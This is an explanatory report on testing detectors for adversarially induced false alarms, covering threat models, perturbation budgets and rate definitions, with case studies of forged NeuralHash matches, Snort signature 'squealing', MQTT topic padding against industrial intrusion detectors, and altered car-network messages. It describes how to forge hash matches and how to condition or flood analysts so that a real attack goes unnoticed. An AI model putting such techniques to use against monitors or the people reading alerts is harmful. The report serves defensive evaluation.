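# Testing classifiers for adversarial false alarms: named attacks, audited budgets and the reporting of failures

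## What an adversarial false alarm is and how a test for one is built

An adversarial false alarm is a harmless input that someone has deliberately altered, without making it harmful, so that an automatic detector flags it. The detector may be a spam filter, a monitor watching a company's network for intruders, a program that looks for machine-written essays, or a filter that screens requests to a chatbot. Most of these detectors compute a score for each input and flag the input if its score reaches a threshold the operator has set.

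Such a detector can flag something harmless, which is a false alarm, or let through something harmful, which is a miss. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses, so operators commonly decide how many false alarms they can tolerate and set the threshold accordingly. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), a paper on doctored images sent to AI models that read both pictures and text, describes the usual method, which is to score a set of clean images, choose a tolerable share α, say 2%, and set the threshold at the score that only that share of the images exceed. A detector's clean false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered harmless inputs that it flags at its threshold.

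A clean false-alarm rate of 1% means that 99 ordinary inputs in 100 score below the threshold. The rate does not show how far below they score, or how large a change would lift them over it. Ordinary performance testing assumes that the data a system meets in use will follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected. In *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2014) identified this as the assumption that fails when an adversary studies the detector and then chooses what to send it. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, set detectors of AI-written text to flag 1% of clean human writing, and under attack the share rose as high as 100%.

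### Who gains from a false alarm

The payoff from slipping past a detector is obvious. Setting one off on purpose looks perverse until one asks who bears the cost.

An adversarial false alarm sometimes harms whoever made or published the input. A politician filmed taking money would like a detector to label the footage AI-generated, and a supporter may get it to do so by circulating a slightly altered copy. The footage is still genuine, but the label gives people a reason to doubt it.

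In other cases the victim is a person whom the detector locks out. If a filter blocks what it flags, an attacker who can tamper with a rival's legitimate messages can cut the rival off. Security researchers had a name for this well before deep learning. In the taxonomy that Biggio and colleagues took over from earlier work, an "integrity violation" gets malicious samples accepted as legitimate, while an "availability violation" denies legitimate users a service, for example by getting their samples classified as malicious. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups attacks differently. For systems that classify or predict, it lists under availability only attacks that corrupt a model or its training data and attacks that increase the computing resources the model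 uses. It classes the altering of inputs to a finished model as "evasion", under integrity, whether the model then accepts a malicious sample or flags a legitimate one. An adversarial false alarm therefore has no entry of its own, which may be one reason testers overlook it.

The last group of victims is the people who read the alerts. Rusert (2025), in *RedHerring Attack*, imagined a website where one model classifies posts, a second model checks them for tampering, and a human moderator reviews whatever the second model flags. The RedHerring attack finds the words the classifier depends on most and inserts extra words beside them, chosen to trigger the tampering detector while leaving the classifier's answer correct. The moderator checks the flagged post and finds nothing wrong with the classification. After enough of these false alarms, the moderator has lost time and stopped trusting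 the detector, and the company may switch it off. Over four sets of texts and three detectors, the attack cut detection accuracy by between 20 and 71 points on average, while the classifiers' accuracy stayed the same or rose.

The detector in that experiment is meant to flag texts that someone has tampered with, and it did so here. Rusert still counts the flag as false because the tampering did the classifier no harm. That fairly describes what the moderator experiences, but it is debatable whether the flag was wrong. Anyone testing for false alarms has to decide what the correct answer is before counting errors.

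Hossain and Moriano (2026), in *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, gave the same motive to an attacker on a car's internal network, who alters ordinary messages so that the intrusion detector repeatedly raises false alarms. The detectors they tested mostly resisted this but did much worse at catching altered attacks, so false alarms are not always easier to provoke than missed attacks.

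### The direction that most tests left out

The idea of a forced false alarm is old, but for a long time few people measured it. The framework of Biggio and colleagues has a setting for the share of legitimate samples that the attacker manipulates, but they set it to zero in all three of their worked examples (spam filtering, biometric identification and network intrusion). In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a widely used guide to testing defences, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) remarked that for malware detection the error of taking a benign program for malware "may be uninteresting". That is right when the defender's only opponents are malware authors, but not when a competitor of the benign program's maker may try to get the program flagged.

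*Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) was an early study to treat both directions together. It distinguished two attacks on out-of-distribution detectors, which reject inputs that do not resemble a model's training data. In an outlier attack, the attacker perturbs an unfamiliar image, such as a photograph of a mailbox, until the detector accepts it, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. In an inlier attack, the attacker perturbs an image of a real stop sign until the detector rejects it as unfamiliar, which is an adversarial false alarm, and the vehicle does not stop. Earlier studies had focused on outliers, and Chen and colleagues believed they were the first to consider inlier attacks.

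The two attacks work in much the same way. Many detectors of unfamiliar images rely on the classifier's confidence, since a familiar image usually makes one class much more probable than the rest. An inlier attack alters a familiar image so that the probabilities even out, and an outlier attack alters an unfamiliar one so that one class dominates. Chen and colleagues allowed each pixel value to change by 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one step on the scale used by ordinary image files and too small to see. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best existing detector ranked a familiar image above an unfamiliar one 98.55% of the time without an attack. With both kinds of image under attack, the figure fell to 34.29%, below the 50% expected from chance. Training on perturbed images of both kinds raised it to 92.69%, but on the harder CIFAR-100, which has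 a hundred classes, the same training reached only 66.61%.

In Chen and colleagues' results, "positive" means familiar, so the "false positive rate" is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector wrongly accepts, not the rate of false alarms. They report it at the threshold where the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, which holds false alarms at 5% by construction. All the damage from the two attacks therefore appears in the false positive rate, which rose from 4.17% to 99.02% for the best existing detector. The study shows that the two attacks together make the detector fail, but it does not report how many stop signs a detector with a fixed threshold would reject.

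### From a claim to an attack

To get that kind of number, a tester must first state a claim that the test could refute, such as "At its 1% threshold, no one who changes each pixel by at most four gray levels can get more than 5% of genuine photographs flagged." "This detector is robust" is too vague because it doesn't specify what would count against it. Carlini and colleagues argue that a stated threat model is a condition of doing science, since without one a claim of robustness is either impossible to falsify or trivially false.

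The practice of specifying the attacker explicitly comes from Biggio and colleagues, who brought together earlier, more piecemeal models. They describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability. The goal is a quantity to maximise, such as the share of spam that gets through. Knowledge covers the training data, the detector's features, the learning algorithm, the final parameters, and any feedback the attacker can get by submitting trial inputs. Capability is what the attacker can change and by how much. Once a tester has fixed these, the best attack can often be calculated. In their spam example, the filter adds up a weight for every word present and treats the email as legitimate if the total is below zero. A spammer who may change at most n words should therefore start with the words that have the largest weights, adding those that indicate legitimate email and disguising those that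 indicate spam. With the signs reversed, the same procedure gives the best way to get a legitimate email flagged, though Biggio and colleagues did not run that attack.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works but may be able to submit inputs and see the outputs. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical and value white-box attacks as a test of the worst case. For testing a defence, Carlini and colleagues advise assuming the attacker has full knowledge, following the old cryptographic principle that security should not depend on keeping the method secret.

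The tester next sets the threshold on clean harmless inputs, separate from those the attack will use, and does not change it afterward. Refitting the threshold after each attack can hide any number of false alarms that a deployed detector, whose threshold is not refitted, would raise. If an attack increases every harmless score by ten points, a threshold refitted to the attacked data also rises by ten points, and the reported false alarm rate stays at 1%.

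Then the tester names the attacks. Because an input can be altered in endless ways, it is practical to choose a few types that each represent a family, such as inserting invisible characters into a text or adding faint noise to an image. This report calls each type an attack archetype, which is not a standard term. For images, the usual starting point is projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point close to the original and repeatedly makes the small change that most favours the attacker's goal, pulling the result back inside the permitted limit after each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) argued for using PGD as a benchmark. Based on runs from 100,000 random starting points around each image, it suggested that a model able to withstand PGD should withstand any attack that relies on the same gradient information.

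Carlini and colleagues advise against relying on PGD alone. They want attacks that differ in kind, and warn that PGD and the closely related basic iterative method are nearly the same attack. They also insist on adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the particular defence. Results from Chen and colleagues show why. When they perturbed CIFAR-10 images to fool the image classifier but not the detector, the detectors rejected only 4% to 13% of them, not far from the 5% of familiar images they would have rejected anyway. Perturbations no larger than these defeated the same detectors when aimed at the detectors themselves.

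An attack that is good at causing misses may be a poor choice for causing false alarms. *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks* (2026) reports on intrusion detectors that store patterns in lookup tables instead of numerical weights. For the standard version, a one-step gradient attack caused the most misses, with a mean rate of 48%, but random noise caused the most false alarms, at 61%.

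### Setting a budget and checking it

Every attack needs a limit on how much it can change the input. Without one, the attacker could replace a holiday snapshot with a forbidden image, and the detector would be right to flag it. This limit is called the perturbation budget, and it is measured in units such as gray levels per pixel, words per email or extra connections on a network. In the general definition that Carlini and colleagues give, the tester chooses a measure of distance between the original and the altered input, and counts only alterations that stay within a distance ε. Testers keep ε small because they assume that small changes leave the correct answer the same.

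An audited budget is one for which the tester has checked, before reading any results, that the altered inputs keep their true label and that a real attacker could make the changes. A budget can pass one check and fail the other. Hossain and Moriano took care to keep the changes feasible. A message on a car's network carries an identifier, a length and up to eight bytes of data. They let the attacker change only the data bytes, by at most 1 or 5 units each, and kept the values to whole numbers in the valid range, so a car's network could carry the altered messages. However, they state that they do not claim the messages keep their meaning. Changing a byte by five units may have no effect on the meaning, or it may change the reported engine temperature. If a changed message now reports something alarming, the alarm is not an error, and the count of false alarms is too high by an unknown amount.

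The main risk in running the attacks is fooling oneself, since an attack with a bug in it looks exactly like a strong defence. Carlini and colleagues list checks that catch many such bugs. A larger budget should never lower the success rate, and with no limit on the budget, success should reach 100%. An attack that takes many steps should beat one that takes a single step, and an attack with white-box access should beat one with black-box access. Doubling the number of steps should make no difference; if it does, the attack had not finished. Attacks also vary a good deal in quality, so a low success rate may reflect only a weak attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), which introduces a benchmark for ranking attacks, warns that inconsistent testing can "create a false sense of security".

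### Two rates that are easy to confuse

After the attack the tester can compute two different percentages, and studies do not agree on what to call them. Write S(x) for the detector's score on a harmless input x, S(x′) for its score on the altered version, and τ for the threshold. The attacked false-alarm rate is the share of all the harmless inputs that the detector now flags:

attacked false-alarm rate = (number of harmless inputs with S(x′) ≥ τ) ÷ (number of harmless inputs)

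The attack success rate leaves out the inputs that the detector had wrong to begin with:

attack success rate = (number with S(x) < τ and S(x′) ≥ τ) ÷ (number with S(x) < τ)

For example, a detector might flag 10 of 1,000 harmless inputs before any attack. If the attack makes it flag 940 of the other 990 and the first 10 stay flagged, the success rate is 940 out of 990, or 94.9%. The attacked false-alarm rate is 950 out of 1,000, or 95.0%.

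With so few clean false alarms the distinction hardly matters. It matters a great deal for a poor detector. Suppose that the detector flags 300 of the 1,000 before the attack, that those 300 stay flagged, and that the attack flips 70 of the remaining 700. The success rate is then 10%, and the attacked false-alarm rate is 37%. Both figures are correct. The first measures what the attacker achieved, and the second measures what the people who sent the harmless inputs have to put up with, most of which is the detector's own doing. The two rates are tied together by the clean rate c and the share r of already flagged inputs that stay flagged:

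attacked false-alarm rate = c × r + (1 − c) × attack success rate

The share r can be less than 1, because an alteration can also push a flagged input back under the threshold. If that had happened to all 10 flagged inputs in the first example, the attacked false-alarm rate would have been 94.0%, below the success rate.

It is safest to interpret a published rate by its denominator, not its name. Carlini and colleagues note that papers differ on whether an input must start out correctly classified. Hossain and Moriano report an "attack success rate" for false alarms, but they divide by all the altered harmless messages, which makes it an attacked false-alarm rate. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026), which tests only for misses, follows the stricter convention and attacks only connections that the detector had flagged, because "an edge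 already missed cannot be evaded".

### Reporting every cell

This report calls each combination of detector, attack archetype and budget a cell, and each cell has its own rate. A failure cell is one in which the detector fails by a criterion the tester wrote down beforehand, such as flagging more than 90% of the altered harmless inputs. Reporting each cell separately is useful because averages across cells can mislead. In *Binarization as an Attack Surface in Weightless Neural Networks*, one family of detectors lost less accuracy under attack than the other, but it let more attacks through and raised fewer false alarms. An operator mainly worried about missed attacks would therefore have chosen the wrong detector by relying on accuracy.

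Testing each attack at several budgets is better than testing it at one, because a detector that fails at a budget of one gray level is less robust than one that fails only at eight. Even reporting a rate for every attack and budget leaves something out, because each rate is an average over inputs. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) points out that a typical claim, such as 90% accuracy under attack at a budget of 4/255, does not show which inputs are easiest to attack. For false alarms, those inputs may belong to particular people, who will trigger the detector repeatedly.

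Carlini and colleagues are wary of large tables of similar attacks, and recommend checking, for each input, whether any attack succeeded. A table of each attack's success rate therefore also needs the share of inputs on which at least one attack succeeded. Suppose a noise attack and a cropping attack each get half of a set of genuine photographs flagged. Each attack's success rate is 50%, but the combined share is 50% if both succeed on the same photographs and 100% if they succeed on different halves.

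## Apple's NeuralHash: harmless images made to match a list of illegal ones

Online services look for known images of child sexual abuse by comparing uploads with a list of short codes computed from those images. The services get the codes from organisations such as the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). They do not hold the images because possessing them is a crime in many countries. Apple wrote a program called NeuralHash to compute these codes. In Apple's tests, it almost never matched a harmless photograph to the list by accident, but outsiders soon learned to produce false matches on purpose.

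### How a photograph becomes a code

A perceptual hash function turns an image into a short code, and images that look alike get the same code or nearly the same one. A cryptographic hash function also turns a file into a short code, but changing one pixel completely changes the code, so anyone could evade a list of such codes by resizing the picture.

Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, describe how NeuralHash does this. It first resizes the photograph to 360 by 360 pixels. A neural network then converts the pixels into 128 numbers that describe the picture's visual features. Training pushes these numbers close together for two versions of one picture and further apart for different pictures. Finally, NeuralHash compares the 128 numbers, taken together as a point z, with 96 fixed dividing planes. Each plane supplies one bit of the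 code, depending on which side of it the point lies:

bit i = 1 if bᵢ · z > 0, and 0 otherwise

Here bᵢ is the direction that defines plane i. A small shift in z changes the code only if it crosses a plane, so a compressed copy of an image can keep the same code. The detector compares only these 96 bits. Any image whose point falls in the same region as a listed image's has the same code, so the detector flags it, whatever it looks like to a person.

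### The plan and its claimed error rate

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would run NeuralHash on users' own devices, on photos about to be uploaded to its iCloud storage service. According to Apple's review of the system's security (Apple, 2021), the device would compare each photo's code with an encrypted copy of the list and attach an encrypted voucher holding the result, which the device could not read. Apple's servers could open only the vouchers for matching photos, and only after the account passed a set number of matches. Each of those vouchers would contain a low-resolution copy of the photo. A second perceptual hash would check the copies, and Apple's reviewers would look at any that passed. If they confirmed the finding, they would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC.

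Apple had compared 100 million harmless photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches, a clean false-alarm rate of 0.000003% per photo. About 500,000 pornographic images of adults produced none. To be cautious, Apple assumed a rate of one in a million, 33 times the measured rate (Apple calls this a margin of two orders of magnitude). It expected to require 30 matches before any review, and put the chance of wrongly flagging a given account below one in a trillion.

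The arithmetic is sound if false matches occur independently. At one false match per million photos, a library of five million would contain five on average, and the chance of 30 or more is about 3 in 100 trillion. But the calculation assumes that nobody is trying to produce matches.

### Accidental collisions and second preimages

Two different images with the same code are called a collision. There are far more possible images than codes, so some collisions must happen by accident. *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), a critique of on-device scanning written by fourteen security researchers, shows two accidental collisions from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs.

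To frame somebody by getting a harmless photo flagged, an attacker must make the photo match a code already on the list. Cryptographers call an image made to match the code of a given image a second preimage. Second preimages are generally harder to find than collisions, because someone who only wants to show that collisions exist can choose both images.

An early version of NeuralHash was already in the iPhone's operating system, and outsiders reverse-engineered it in about two weeks. On 18 August, Schneier (2021), in *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered*, reported the first collision and predicted that harmless images classified as prohibited would come next. According to Abelson and colleagues, within 48 hours of the program's publication people had made several such images (second preimages) and released a toolkit for making more.

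### Ten thousand photographs and a list of dogs

Struppek and colleagues measured how often the attack works, which a handful of examples cannot show. They extracted the network and the dividing planes from a Mac, so their attacker had full, white-box access. They used the codes of 20,580 dog photographs in place of the list of illegal images. They then tried to alter 10,000 other photographs from ImageNet until each had exactly the same code as one of the dog photographs.

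For each photograph, they targeted the dog code that differed from the photograph's own code in the fewest bits. This is easier than matching one particular code, but it is a reasonable model of the attack, since a person trying to cause a false alarm has no reason to care which entry the photo matches. It assumes that the attacker knows many of the codes on the list.

The attack succeeded on 90.81% of the photographs. The procedure set no fixed limit on the changes but penalised visible change, measured by structural similarity, which equals 1 when two images are identical. The altered photographs averaged 0.965. In Struppek and colleagues' measurements, the most heavily altered pixel value in each photograph changed by about 40 of the 255 gray levels on average. Chen and colleagues had allowed a change of one level in their attacks on detectors of unfamiliar images. Most of the altered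 photographs had patches of colour, often hardly noticeable but sometimes conspicuous.

The 90.81% success rate therefore applies with no limit on how much the attack could change a photograph. The number of photographs that would have matched under a limit of, say, eight gray levels is unknown. This omission matters less for this kind of attack, because a coloured blotch on a picture of a protest march doesn't change what the picture shows, so the correct answer stays the same. The blotch matters only if it makes the recipient suspicious.

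Avoiding a match took much smaller changes to the image than forcing a false one, because changing one bit of the code is enough to prevent an exact match, while a false alarm requires all 96 bits to be right. When Struppek and colleagues tried only to change a photograph's code, they succeeded every time, and the largest change to any pixel value averaged about half a gray level.

Apple put the rate of accidental matches at 3 in 100 million, while attacks succeed about 9 times in 10, a rate some 30 million times higher. The photographs and lists were different, but the difference between dogs and NCMEC's list does not explain a gap that large. Both rates can be true of the same program. The accidental rate depends on what share of all possible codes is on the list, and 20,580 out of 2⁹⁶ is a tiny share. The attack rate depends on whether a given photograph can be altered to match any code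 on the list, and most of them could.

The requirement of 30 matches offers little protection against an attacker for the same reason. It reduced a small chance of accidental error to a negligible one, but an attacker with a 90.81% success rate needs about 33 photographs, on average, to get 30 that match, and can check each one before sending it.

### What the later checks would have caught

All of this concerns the first stage of Apple's system. The security blog Educated Guesswork listed three further obstacles to a forged match: the secrecy of the list, the second hash and the human reviewers.

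The copy of the list on the device was encrypted, so an attacker could not read off a code to aim at. That would stop a prankster, but anyone who has an image and knows it is on the list can get its code by running NeuralHash on it. Struppek and colleagues add that a person with a large enough collection of illegal images could expect some of them to be listed. The possible attackers are therefore people who already trade in such material and officials with access to it.

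The second hash is a more serious obstacle. Apple said it would choose this hash specifically to reject harmless images altered to fool NeuralHash, and would run it only on its own servers. Struppek and colleagues themselves suggest a hidden second hash as a defence. Abelson and colleagues were doubtful, citing work in which attackers evaded several hashes at once. But making an image stop matching a listed one under every hash is easier than making a harmless image match it under every hash, including one the attacker cannot run.

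Secrecy of this kind does not always last. Microsoft never published the algorithm behind PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash that many large platforms use, but working copies leaked. *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function* (Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) mathematically describes a function whose outputs were identical to PhotoDNA's on a large set of test images. The paper reports using this function to make second preimages on a laptop in seconds or minutes, with success rates close or equal to 100% for its attacks.

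Apple's reviewers would decide only whether a low-resolution copy of the flagged photo showed child abuse. They would not compare the photo with the listed image, which Apple did not have. If the copy showed a protest march, they would see that the match was false, and Apple said they would then leave the account alone and refer the matter to its engineers. The decision would be harder for a harmless picture that resembled child abuse at low resolution. Reviewers can also be overwhelmed. Struppek and colleagues and Abelson and colleagues both describe attackers flooding the system with false matches, which would do the same damage as the pointless alerts sent to the moderator in Rusert's example. Even so, *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on verifying images and video, recommends human checking as a remedy for collisions.

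The chance of a wrongful report is the product of three chances:

P(30 matches) × P(second hash agrees, given 30 matches) × P(reviewers err, given both)

For accidental matches, the first factor is so small that the other two hardly matter, and Apple's figure of one in a trillion comes from that factor alone. In an attack, the first factor can be close to 1. The risk then depends on the other two, and Apple's review of the system gives no measured rate for either. The published attacks therefore refute any claim that NeuralHash itself resists forged matches, but they do not show that an attacker could have got an innocent person reported. More likely, the reviewers would have wasted a lot of work.

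Abelson and colleagues were more worried about governments. A state could alter an illegal image to have the same code as, say, a photo of a political rival, and get it onto the list. People's unaltered copies of the rival's photo would then match. Apple answered that a listed code had to come from organisations in two separate jurisdictions, and that its reviewers would reject the matches anyway. Abelson and colleagues replied that states collude, and that Apple had given way to governments before.

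### The end of the plan, and hashes since

Apple postponed the launch in September 2021. It dropped the plan in December 2022, saying in a statement quoted by Gizmodo that children "can be protected without companies combing through personal data". CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* (2022) attributed the decision to criticism over privacy.

NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose Apple has not disclosed. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (2026), Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel tested it on photographs that nobody had altered to cause a match. They found no false collisions among 202,599 photographs without people, but 12 among the same number of celebrity portraits, the first after about 70,000 images. Apple reproduced the results. If the hash's 96 bits were evenly spread and independent, the first collision should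 take around 280 trillion images. Because portraits resemble one another, many of their bits tend to be the same, so the hash distinguishes far fewer faces than its length suggests.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel report a false positive rate of 0.01% for these portraits, but it isn't comparable with Apple's figure. They count every photo that collides with any other in the collection, so the rate rises as the collection grows, whereas Apple compared each photo with a fixed list. Twelve collisions among some 20 billion pairs of portraits is one in 1.7 billion. At that rate, a list of only 1,700 similar portraits would give each new portrait roughly a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, which was Apple's worst-case assumption. The real list isn't made up of posed celebrity portraits, and Apple's test against it found a much lower rate. Still, a clean false-alarm rate measured over all sorts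 of photographs may understate the rate for people who mostly photograph faces.

PhotoDNA also did worse than a widely repeated estimate, which put its false positives at no more than 1 in 50 billion. It flags similar codes as well as identical ones, so its errors depend on the cut-off for similarity. On the same portraits, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found one false match at a strict cut-off and 32 at a looser one. The strict cut-off missed 24.1% of near-duplicates, and the looser one missed 17.8%.

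Recent attempts to fix perceptual hashes have focused on missed matches. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CertPHash*, trained a new hash to provide provable guarantees against evasion when changes to an image stay within a set limit. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, tested a defence on eight existing hashes. It slightly changes each image before publication, then compares many noisy versions of an upload with the original and takes the majority result. The defence cut the average success rate of white-box attackers who altered a listed image to escape a match from 98.6% to 11.8%. Sun and colleagues also checked that unrelated images still rarely matched by accident, a test NeuralHash would have passed in 2021, but they did not try to forge a match.

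## Intrusion detectors and machine monitors: false alarms from valid traffic and plausible readings

An intrusion detector watches the traffic on a network and alerts staff when something looks like an attack. The oldest kind works rather like Apple's image matching, comparing each packet (the small unit in which a network carries data) with a list of signatures, patterns typical of known attacks. Apple encrypted its list, so an attacker had to find a code to aim at before optimising an image towards it. Snort, a free detector, publishes its signatures, so an attacker can read a rule and write a packet that matches it.

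### Squealing

Patton, Yurcik and Doss did this in *An Achilles' Heel in Signature-Based IDS* (2001) and called it "squealing", since Snort's logo is a pig. One rule they discuss looked for NetBus, a program that gives an intruder control of someone else's computer. The rule raised an alert for any packet sent from port 12345 of a machine on the home network with the two flags that accept a new connection. It did not check whether anyone had asked for a connection or whether NetBus was present.

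Patton and colleagues wrote a tool that could trigger almost every signature in Snort 1.6.3, several hundred alerts in all, but did not release it. Mutz, Vigna and Kemmerer (2003) gave a more exact count in *An Experience Developing an IDS Stimulator for the Black-Box Testing*. Their program automatically turned Snort's rules into packets, and for 949 of the 1,243 rules in version 1.8.6 (76%), the packets triggered the right alert consistently over 100 runs. None of the packets could exploit anything. Because the percentage counts rules rather than packets, it measures how much of Snort's rule set an attacker could trigger at will.

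Patton and colleagues were mainly concerned with how false alerts affect the people reading them. A burst of false alerts could hide a real attack, and forged sender addresses could make one company appear to be attacking another. Once staff know that anyone can fake an alert, the log loses much of its value as evidence. In the subtlest use, conditioning, the attacker triggers the same harmless alert until the administrator marks it as a false positive, then carries out a real attack using the activity that staff have learned to ignore.

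The study made these arguments without testing any administrators, but they are plausible because of how companies staff the job. *Fun with Packets*, the paper that introduced a similar tool called Stick, remarked that organisations hire just enough people to handle a normal load of alarms. According to Patton and colleagues, Stick could imitate 450 attacks in two seconds.

Their preferred remedy was for the detector to track connections, so that a packet from the middle of a conversation counts only if the conversation exists. When Mutz and colleagues turned on this feature in Snort, all 739 alerts that depended on a connection disappeared, while the other 210, which involved protocols without connections, remained. This was an easy test, because the program never tried to open a connection. An attacker who did open one would get past the check, but would need an address that can receive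 replies, which makes it harder to blame somebody else.

In a message titled *Re: Patch for stick*, Roesch (2001), who wrote Snort, explained why a fix aimed at one tool does not last. He pointed out that a company with secret code could recognise Stick by incidental features, such as the values it put in certain header fields. Snort's code was public, so attackers could read any such countermeasure and change those features.

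Mutz and colleagues also sent packets made from the 949 rules to Net Prowler, a commercial detector with secret signatures, and it raised alerts for only 10.7% of them. They then ran seven real attacks, and Net Prowler missed five, so the low alert rate is weak evidence of robustness. For one of the two attacks it caught, it had ignored the fake version, as a good detector should. For most of the others, it more likely had no signature for the attack, real or fake. Seven attacks are a small sample, but the check takes little effort, and any report of a low false-alarm rate should include one like it.

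### Spaces after a sensor reading

Newer detectors learn from examples of harmless and malicious traffic instead of using a list. Research often still treats their false alarms as accidents. *BARS* (2026), a method for reducing false alarms, assumes that the attacker wants to go unnoticed.

In *Uncovering and Understanding FPR Manipulation Attack in Industrial IoT Networks*, Ahsan and Liu (2026) assumed an attacker who has taken over a sensor but knows nothing about the detector's design or training data. Sensors in many factories report their readings through MQTT, a lightweight messaging protocol. A sensor publishes each reading under a topic, such as "Building1/Floor3/Sensor1", and a server passes it on to the topic's subscribers. The attacker adds up to three spaces to the topic name and many more after the reading, which requires no gradients or trial submissions.

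The four detectors were neural networks trained on Edge-IIoTset, a public dataset of industrial traffic with 14 kinds of attack. None of those attacks uses MQTT, so a detector could reasonably have learned that MQTT traffic is always harmless. Before the attack, all four classified every published MQTT reading correctly. Ahsan and Liu then tested them on 83,016 padded packets. One detector flagged 80.19% of them, and the other three flagged 100%. Because the clean false-alarm rate was zero, these attack success rates are also the false-alarm rates under attack. The best detector labelled every packet it flagged as an "uploading" attack, with a confidence above 0.9 in 95% of cases.

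Ahsan and Liu sent real packets to an MQTT server that accepted only topics matching a given pattern. They first confirmed that the server rejected packets that broke the pattern, then sent the padded ones, and the server's acknowledgements showed that it accepted them. They then computed the dataset's 61 features from the recorded traffic. This shows that an attacker could make the change. It is almost as clear that the packets stayed harmless, since trailing spaces do not alter a temperature. However, MQTT treats a padded topic as a different topic, so a program subscribed to the exact old name would not receive the reading.

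The padding may not have caused all of the false alarms. The unpadded packets came from the dataset, which other researchers recorded on another network, while the padded ones came from Ahsan and Liu's laboratory, so some of the alarms may have come from the change of network. In an analysis of the first detector, message length mattered most, and padding does change it. But the checksum also mattered, and it changes with almost anything in the packet. Sending unpadded packets through the same laboratory would separate the two effects.

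Retraining removed the false alarms but weakened detection of some real attacks. Ahsan and Liu added five padded packets to the training data for every hundred ordinary MQTT packets, and the retrained detectors correctly classified padded packets from the same batch. But the detector they studied most closely went from catching 51% of port scans, in which an intruder probes a machine for open services, to catching none. Its catch rate for SQL injection, an attack on databases, fell from 92% to 19%. It got much better at catching password attacks, and its overall accuracy fell only from 95% to 94% because most of the traffic is harmless. Measuring only false alarms and overall accuracy would therefore have made the retraining look successful.

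### What the false alarms cost the analysts

Ahsan and Liu also simulated the effect on a security team that takes 30 seconds to investigate an alert and can therefore handle 120 an hour. The team receives between 115 and 119 alerts an hour, of which between 0.8% and 16% are false alarms. Over a day, the total waiting time of genuine alerts rose from 9.49 hours to 11.41 hours, which the paper reports as a delay of up to two hours. That total covers more than 2,300 genuine alerts, so the average extra delay is about three seconds per alert.

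Even the starting figure is hard to reconcile with the model. When alerts arrive at random and each takes the same time to handle, the textbook formula for the average wait in a settled queue is

W = ρ ÷ (2μ(1 − ρ))

where μ is the number of alerts the team can handle in an hour and ρ is the share of that capacity in use. At 117 alerts an hour the formula gives a wait of almost ten minutes per alert, whereas 9.49 hours divided among a day's alerts is about 12 seconds. The simulation is better evidence that false alarms cause delay than of how much.

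The formula also shows why a few false alarms can hurt a team with "just enough" people. At 117 alerts an hour, the team can handle three more an hour. Three false alarms every two hours would use half of that spare capacity and double the average wait to about 20 minutes. Ahsan and Liu kept the total number of alerts fixed, so their false alarms replaced genuine ones and did not add to the load.

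A real attacker would have no reason to limit the attack in this way. The scenario has 50,000 sensors, each publishing one message a second. If the attacker controlled 1% of them and the detector flagged 80% of their messages, it would raise about 400 false alarms a second. No team can read alerts that fast, so the damage would depend on whether the alerting software groups repeated alerts from one device. The simulation doesn't model this grouping.

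### Why protocol rules can serve as a budget

Image tests use the size of a numerical change to judge whether an input's meaning is preserved, but size is a poor guide for network traffic. One wrong bit in a header can make a packet invalid, while hundreds of spaces after a sensor reading do not change the reading. *PLAA* (2026), a paper on disguising malicious traffic, argues that obeying the protocol matters more than similarity to the original, an argument that applies equally to harmless traffic.

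In Ahsan and Liu's measurements, the padded packets were on average about five times as far from the original MQTT packets as the real attacks were. A numerical budget small enough to keep harmless packets away from the attacks would have ruled out the padding, so a tester who used one would have missed the problem.

Protocol rules also make packet fields depend on one another. A longer reading increases the length that MQTT records, the length recorded one layer down, and the sequence number of the next packet, and it changes the checksum. *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) contrasts attacks that produce traffic someone can send with attacks that edit a table of feature values and often assume that matching traffic exists. An attacker who raised only one of the two lengths in the table would describe a packet that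 cannot exist. Ahsan and Liu avoided this by building the packet first and then computing the features.

The drawback is that this budget can't be set to different sizes, because a packet either obeys the rules or does not. The topic must fit the server's pattern, and the whole message must usually fit into 1,460 bytes, which leaves room for a lot of padding. Ahsan and Liu give each detector a single rate that combines all amounts of padding. Counting the spaces would have distinguished a detector that ten spaces can fool from a better one that takes a thousand.

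### Small changes to a car's messages

The study of car networks by Hossain and Moriano used both kinds of limit. *The Evolving Security of the Internet of Vehicles*, a survey, writes them as separate conditions on a change δ to a message x:

‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ is a valid message

The first condition is the numerical budget, here one or five units per data byte, and the second is the protocol's rules.

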